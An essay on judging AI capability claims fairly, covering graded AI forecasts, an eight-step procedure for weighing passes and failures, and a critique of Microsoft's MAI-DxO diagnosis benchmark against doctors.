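An exam is informative about people because those who can't do the job usually fail it. Suppose 95% of competent people pass and 20% of incompetent people do. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.20, or nearly 5. If 95% of competent models pass but 90% of incompetent ones do too, the ratio for a model is only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Even if the model had no leaked questions or answers, a pass would be almost no evidence that it can interview a client or notice that a file is missing.

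In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, advised hospitals to stop training radiologists because he expected software to read scans better than they could within five years. Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job, however, and AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists his forecast among those that failed.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two models that lead its index of benchmark results. Mowshowitz finds that Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted, a weakness he thought newer models no longer had.

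Programming is a larger-scale example of the gap between a task and a job. The computer scientist Narayanan recalls that many people believed in 2025 that software engineers would be obsolete once AI could write nearly all the code. AI now does so on many teams, and they still need engineers. These teams release software moderately faster, but Narayanan thinks it is unclear whether users are better off.

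In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first test, leading AI agents carried out open-ended research and wrote papers, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. This is good evidence of a gap, but showing that it is growing would require results on comparable open-ended tasks from at least two dates. They plan to repeat the test with better models. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, so they are not predicting that the agents will always fail.

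### Who expected too little

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
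|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
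| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves an open problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd had been more optimistic than most about the first two, so the typical forecaster was further off. The last row comes from a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 researchers, whose median answer was about 28 years too late. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few to predict the progress in mathematics, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy."

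Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. According to Todd, a good rule was to expect whatever they promised within six months to take six to 18 months. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress published in 2025, was also somewhat too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped create the scenario, found that progress on its numerical predictions was about 65% as fast as forecast, and later revised that to about 75%. But the scenario underestimated revenue, projecting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

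None of this shows that asymmetric weighing caused the errors. Todd gives three other reasons for his errors. He wasn't sure that the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also read benchmark scores on the wrong scale. When a score doubles at a steady rate, a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, although it looks much smaller. And he expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. A person can make all three mistakes while treating successes and failures alike. Researchers would have to record how forecasters changed their forecasts after particular results to find out whether they discounted successes.

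The rows of the table are not independent either. If progress in general sped up unexpectedly, that alone would have made forecasters too slow on most questions. The questions also lean towards benchmarks. Most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees they were right.

### Which predictions people remember

AI Forecast Ledger, which tracks 12 of the most prominent public predictions about AI, reaches a very different result from Todd. By August 2026 it had settled five predictions, and only the one that AI would win a gold medal at the mathematics olympiad by 2025 had come true. The other four were all too optimistic. One was that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, though Narayanan says many teams have since reached that level.

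The two results are compatible, because predictions that attract attention are often extreme, and the median answer on a forecasting panel is much less likely to attract it. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) is even more selective, since it collects only optimistic forecasts and marks the closed ones as falsified. It includes a 1958 prediction by Herbert Simon and Allen Newell that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Deep Blue's win came 29 years after that deadline. The entry is a fair example of bad timing, but a sceptic who said in 1958 that no machine would ever beat the champion would also have been wrong, and the archive would not include that prediction.

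Enthusiasts remember the opposite list, of things that experts said AI would never do. It includes the examples from Marcus and LeCun, but these were chosen for this section because later models overturned them, so they can't show how often such claims fail. A fair count would start with every claim of a lasting limit published in, say, 2022, before anyone knew the outcomes. Even that count would be biased, because a single success can refute the claim that AI will never do something, but no number of failures can conclusively confirm it, so the wrong claims get settled while any correct ones remain unresolved.

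## A procedure for weighing both kinds of result

Asymmetric weighing is easiest to avoid before the result is known, when nobody has a score to defend or explain away. Five of the eight steps below therefore come before the test.

1. State the capability claim. Name the system, the kind of task and the conditions, and say whether "can" means at least once, reliably or by a general method. A single success can establish that a system does something at least once and leave its reliability wide open.
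2. List rival explanations for a pass and for a failure. Leaked answers or shortcuts could explain a pass, and unclear instructions or a marking error could explain a failure. A tester who writes only one list will investigate only one kind of result.
3. Estimate the guess rate and the slip rate, if only as ranges. Capable people can try the items, and so can a system known to lack the ability. These rates determine how much a pass and a failure should count.
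4. Write down how far a pass would move the estimate, and how far a failure would. If a pass would change nothing, a failure can't change anything either. Readers usually meet a result after the fact, but they can imagine the same study with the opposite result and ask whether they would have accepted its method.
5. Match instructions, worked examples, tools and time between people and models, unless the claim itself calls for a difference. Otherwise the comparison partly measures who had more help.
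6. Run a control for which the rival explanations predict different results. To find out how much arithmetic slips contributed to failures on altered maths problems, for instance, Ivanova and colleagues suggest giving the models a calculator. Anyone can invent a plausible excuse, and a control tests whether it is true.
7. Audit failed items as closely as passed ones. If testers look for marking errors only among the failures, every correction raises the score. If they look for leaks only among the passes, every correction lowers it. When there are too many items to read, they can draw a random sample of each kind.
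8. Report the uncertainty, then update. Results that share a cause count as few. Litwin and Parente (2026), in *Performance of Claude 3.5 Sonnet Compared to Human Readers*, had an older model attempt 20 medical cases repeatedly. It was always right on nine, always wrong on ten and right 90% of the time on the last, so the repeats added almost nothing.

If nobody can run the control in step 6, the rival explanation stays on the list and the range in step 3 stays wide.

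### Two earlier sets of advice

Other work supports most of these steps. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Melanie Mitchell draws six principles from research on babies and animals. Ivanova and colleagues, who criticised Apple's altered maths problems on statistical grounds, name three elements of a rigorous evaluation.

| Advice | Source | Steps it supports |
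|---|---|---|
| Watch for your own tendency to see human traits in machines | Mitchell | 2 |
| Doubt every hypothesis, including your own, and design controls | Mitchell | 2, 6 |
| Test new variations of the items | Mitchell | 6 |
| Be curious about how the system gets its answers | Mitchell | 2, 7 |
| Separate performance from competence | Mitchell | 2, 5, 6 |
| Analyse failures and welcome negative results | Mitchell | 7 |
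| State assumptions and consider alternative explanations | Ivanova and colleagues | 1, 2 |
| Measure uncertainty | Ivanova and colleagues | 8 |
| Check whether test items were in the training data | Ivanova and colleagues | 2, 6 |

Mitchell's example of the difference between performance and competence is a good model for handling a failure. The psychologist Jean Piaget noticed that babies under about nine months don't search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and concluded that they don't know it still exists. Many later researchers disagreed, arguing that a baby might know the toy is there but forget to look for it, or be unable to coordinate the movements to reach it.

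Neither set of advice covers step 3. A tester could follow all nine recommendations and still dismiss a pass on a leaked test as worthless but treat a failure on the same test as decisive. Step 4 has only indirect support. Ivanova and colleagues quote the statistician Philip Stark, who warns that people who never ask what the data would look like if their theory were false are probably reinforcing a bias.

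Both sets of advice also give more help against overrating a model than against underrating one. Mitchell lists six reasons why a benchmark score may overestimate a model's abilities but no matching reasons for underestimates, though the principle about competence applies to both. Checking for leaked test items can only lower confidence in a pass. But Ivanova and colleagues used their advice mainly to question a verdict against the models, so it can also help against underrating them.

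### Opponents who design a test together

Mitchell admires a long dispute over whether babies prefer helpful puppets. In 2007 researchers reported that babies as young as six months preferred a puppet that pushed a climber up a hill to one that pushed it down. In 2012 another group noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill in the helpful scenes but didn't bounce in the unhelpful ones. When they moved the bounce to the unhelpful scenes, the babies preferred the puppet that pushed the climber down, and when the climber bounced in both, they chose the two puppets equally often. The original study's lead author replied in 2015 that the new scenes may have hidden what the climber was trying to do. In 2024 a repeat of the original study in 37 laboratories found no significant preference.

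That took 17 years, and few AI models stay in use for even two. In an *adversarial collaboration*, opponents design one test together. Before anyone collects data, they agree on the items, the marking and what each side predicts. This makes it much harder for the losing side to blame the method.

This approach would have suited the argument over whether poor counting explained the failures on shuffled alphabets. The two sides could have agreed beforehand to test each model's counting separately and then look only at analogies whose counting step the model had got right. If counting was the problem, the models should have solved nearly all of those.

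In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute organized an adversarial collaboration between people who feared an AI catastrophe and forecasters who doubted it. They searched together for questions whose answers would change their minds, but their estimates of the risk barely moved. The forecasts were about events decades away, so no test could settle them in the meantime. A dispute about what a current model can do is better suited to this method, provided the two sides predict different results.

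### Microsoft's diagnosis study

On 22 October 2026, the journal *Science* published a Microsoft study in which an AI system called MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Doctors scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

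*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the study in detail. The doctor or AI system reads two or three sentences about a patient, then types questions and orders tests. A language model called the gatekeeper has the whole case file and responds. Another model grades the final diagnosis. MAI-DxO is one language model playing five doctors, one of whom argues against the group's favourite diagnosis.

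The study bears most directly on a narrow claim, that MAI-DxO diagnoses hard written cases more reliably than a general doctor working alone. The table lists rival explanations for the AI's successes and the doctors' failures. All the checks except the one on references come from the 2025 version.

| Rival explanation | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The AI had memorized the cases | The 56 newest cases, most of them later than the models' training data | About the same score |
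| The gatekeeper gave hints | Doctors read 508 of its replies | They flagged eight, none of which gave away the diagnosis |
| The marking was too generous | Microsoft's doctors marked 112 diagnoses again | They disagreed on five, and found the original marking too strict on four |
| The AI ordered more tests | A version with a budget | 80% right at $2,396 a case, against the doctors' 20% at $2,963 |
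| The doctors had no references | References allowed in 2026 | The doctors rose from 22% to 36% |
| The doctors had no specialists to consult | None | Unknown |

The journal published the cases between 2017 and 2025, so many of them could have been in the training data. They are behind a paywall, but Nori and colleagues accept that some models may have trained on them. Memorization is still a poor explanation for the 2025 result. If the AI would have done no better than the doctors' 20% without stored answers, it would have had to memorize 77% of the cases to reach the 82% that the standard version of MAI-DxO scored (0.77 + 0.23 × 0.20 ≈ 0.82). Its score should then have fallen steeply on the newest cases, but it didn't. There were only 56 of these, so the comparison could have missed a fall of about ten points, but not one of 40 or 50.

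That check applies to the models of 2025. A newer model's training data may include all 304 cases, so researchers need to repeat the comparison for each new model, using newer cases. The 83% can't serve as such a check because *SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, reports combined results for the held-out cases and those available during development.

Chance doesn't plausibly explain the gap. The 95% confidence interval for 83% of 304 cases runs from about 79% to 87%, far above the doctors' score.

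The conditions were less equal than the shared interface suggests. In 2025 the doctors could not search the web, because they might have found the published answers. They had no time limit, but the researchers asked them to finish as many cases as they could, and they spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) points out that the 2026 doctors were not specialists working together either. A lone generalist is the right comparison if the claim is about a remote clinic, but not if it is about a large hospital, where a generalist would refer a puzzling case to a specialist.

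The AI's failures need the same attention. In *顶刊给“AI医生”正名*, the Chinese outlet 字母榜 (2026) describes a case from the study in which a patient kept falling, bruised easily and was losing teeth. Plain GPT-5 investigated nerve disorders and missed the diagnosis. MAI-DxO connected the bleeding gums with earlier stomach surgery and a diet with little fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and found scurvy. Some of the plain model's failures may therefore be due to poor elicitation, though one chosen example can't show how many.

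### What the emergency cases add

Doctors call a rare disease a zebra and a common one a horse. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* raised the question of whether the 2025 version of MAI-DxO was "finding zebras, not recognising horses". The emergency cases in the 2026 study are more typical, and MAI-DxO diagnosed 80% of them correctly, while doctors diagnosed 47%. Its lead shrank from 47 points to 33, mostly because the doctors did better.

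These cases probably come from the benchmark's other set of real patients, which Nori and colleagues drew from de-identified hospital records. Researchers must complete training and sign an agreement to see these records, so the records are less likely than journal articles to be in a model's training data. *MIMIC-IV-ED* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes a related emergency database that covers 2011 to 2019, so dates alone don't rule out that a model was trained on the records.

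Other researchers have found smaller leads with different systems:

- A team from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center tested an OpenAI model on the cases of actual emergency patients, as Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) gives the scores as 67% for the model and 55% for doctors, counting diagnoses that were nearly right.
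- Satalkin (2026), in *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, compared a system called Doctorina with eight doctors on 150 invented consultations in Polish. It scored 82% and they scored 57%, a lead of 25 points with a 95% confidence interval from 18 to 33.

The tests differ too much to average their leads, but the leads are all in the same direction. The tests also share a weakness, since the AI did not examine a patient in person in any of them.

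The 2025 benchmark also did not test for false alarms. It contained no healthy patients, so it would not have penalized a system that suspected serious disease in everyone. Suppose 10 people in 1,000 have a disease, and a tool detects 80% of them but also flags 10% of the others. It would find 8 real cases and raise 99 false alarms.

### Three readings

A habitual sceptic would say the result shows only a good memory, because the cases were already published, the patients were simulated and the doctors worked alone. The same person might cite GPT-5's failure to recognize scurvy as a sign of what these models are really like. If the doctors had scored 83% and the AI 36%, the sceptic would probably not have objected to the simulation.

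Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) limits its comparison of AI with doctors to general physicians and complex cases. A habitual enthusiast would drop both limits and say that AI is now more than twice as good as doctors, a reading Microsoft encouraged by calling its announcement *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The enthusiast would also treat the doctors' errors as a measure of their ability while expecting a better prompt to fix the AI's.

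The procedure gives a different answer for each claim. MAI-DxO very probably beats generalists working alone on hard written cases. The study is also good evidence that the system would do well on the written records of ordinary emergency patients, though the size of its lead is uncertain. The study is weak evidence that the system would beat a hospital team, and it did not measure whether using the system would make patients healthier.

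Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel in which patients will use MAI-DxO and doctors will assess them independently. Both sides could write down their predictions now. If the system's lead disappears with real patients, the complaint about simulations was right, but if most of the lead remains, the complaint is much weaker.

### Mistakes with unequal costs

Sceptics of medical AI can defend their position better by pointing out that overrating a diagnostic tool can harm patients than by criticising the simulation. For dangerous abilities, underrating is the worse mistake, because officials who think a model can't attack computer systems may leave the public unprotected. So perhaps evaluators should demand strong proof of a medical skill but accept weak proof of a dangerous one.

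When one kind of mistake would do more harm than another, it can be reasonable to change how likely something must be before acting on it, but the estimate of how likely it is should stay the same. Suppose testers think there is a 30% chance that a model can find most of the serious flaws in hospital software, and two organizations read their report.

A hospital is considering whether to replace its security reviewers with the model. It would save $1 million if the model has the ability and lose $9 million if it doesn't. If p is the chance that the model has it, the switch pays only if

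p × 1 > (1 − p) × 9, which means p > 90%

A government agency is considering whether to spend $1 million on defences against attackers who might use the model. The defences would prevent $20 million of damage if the model has the ability, so they are worth buying if

p × 20 > 1, which means p > 5%

At 30%, the hospital should keep its reviewers and the agency should buy the defences. If testers had shaded the estimate down to 3% to protect patients, the agency would have left the public exposed, and if they had shaded it up to 95% to protect the public, the hospital would have dismissed its reviewers. Testers seldom know every decision that will depend on their report, so they can't choose a distortion that is safe for all of them. Shading also counts the same caution twice if the reader already applies a strict threshold.

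A defender of asymmetry can answer that most people read "it works" or "it doesn't" rather than a probability, and that announcing either one has consequences. That is a good reason to consider the consequences of being wrong when giving a verdict. But someone who has to give a one-word answer should also state the threshold they used and publish the estimate beside it. The consequences of an error can also reasonably affect how much testing to do. A hospital has good reason to pay for a thousand more cases before it relies on a tool, as long as it would count passes and failures by the same rule.

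Weighing evidence well includes scrutinizing interested parties more strictly, regardless of the consequences of a mistake. A company can run several tests and announce only a pass. Like a success picked from many attempts, that pass is weaker evidence than a pass on the only test the company ran. A reader who doesn't know how many tests the company ran is right to discount the announcement.

Successes and failures alike should be discounted according to the source's interest in the result. Littrell (2026), in *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed*, reports that the American Medical Association and five specialist societies objected to people describing AI as smarter than doctors. The groups may be right, but their members' standing is at stake, just as Microsoft's sales are. If such a group publicized an AI failure, readers should ask the same question about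 how many tests it had run.

Microsoft's researchers have published the benchmark's code, and other teams can license the journal's cases and rerun the test. If independent teams get similar scores, including on cases newer than the model's training data, Microsoft's stake in the result is no longer a reason to discount it.
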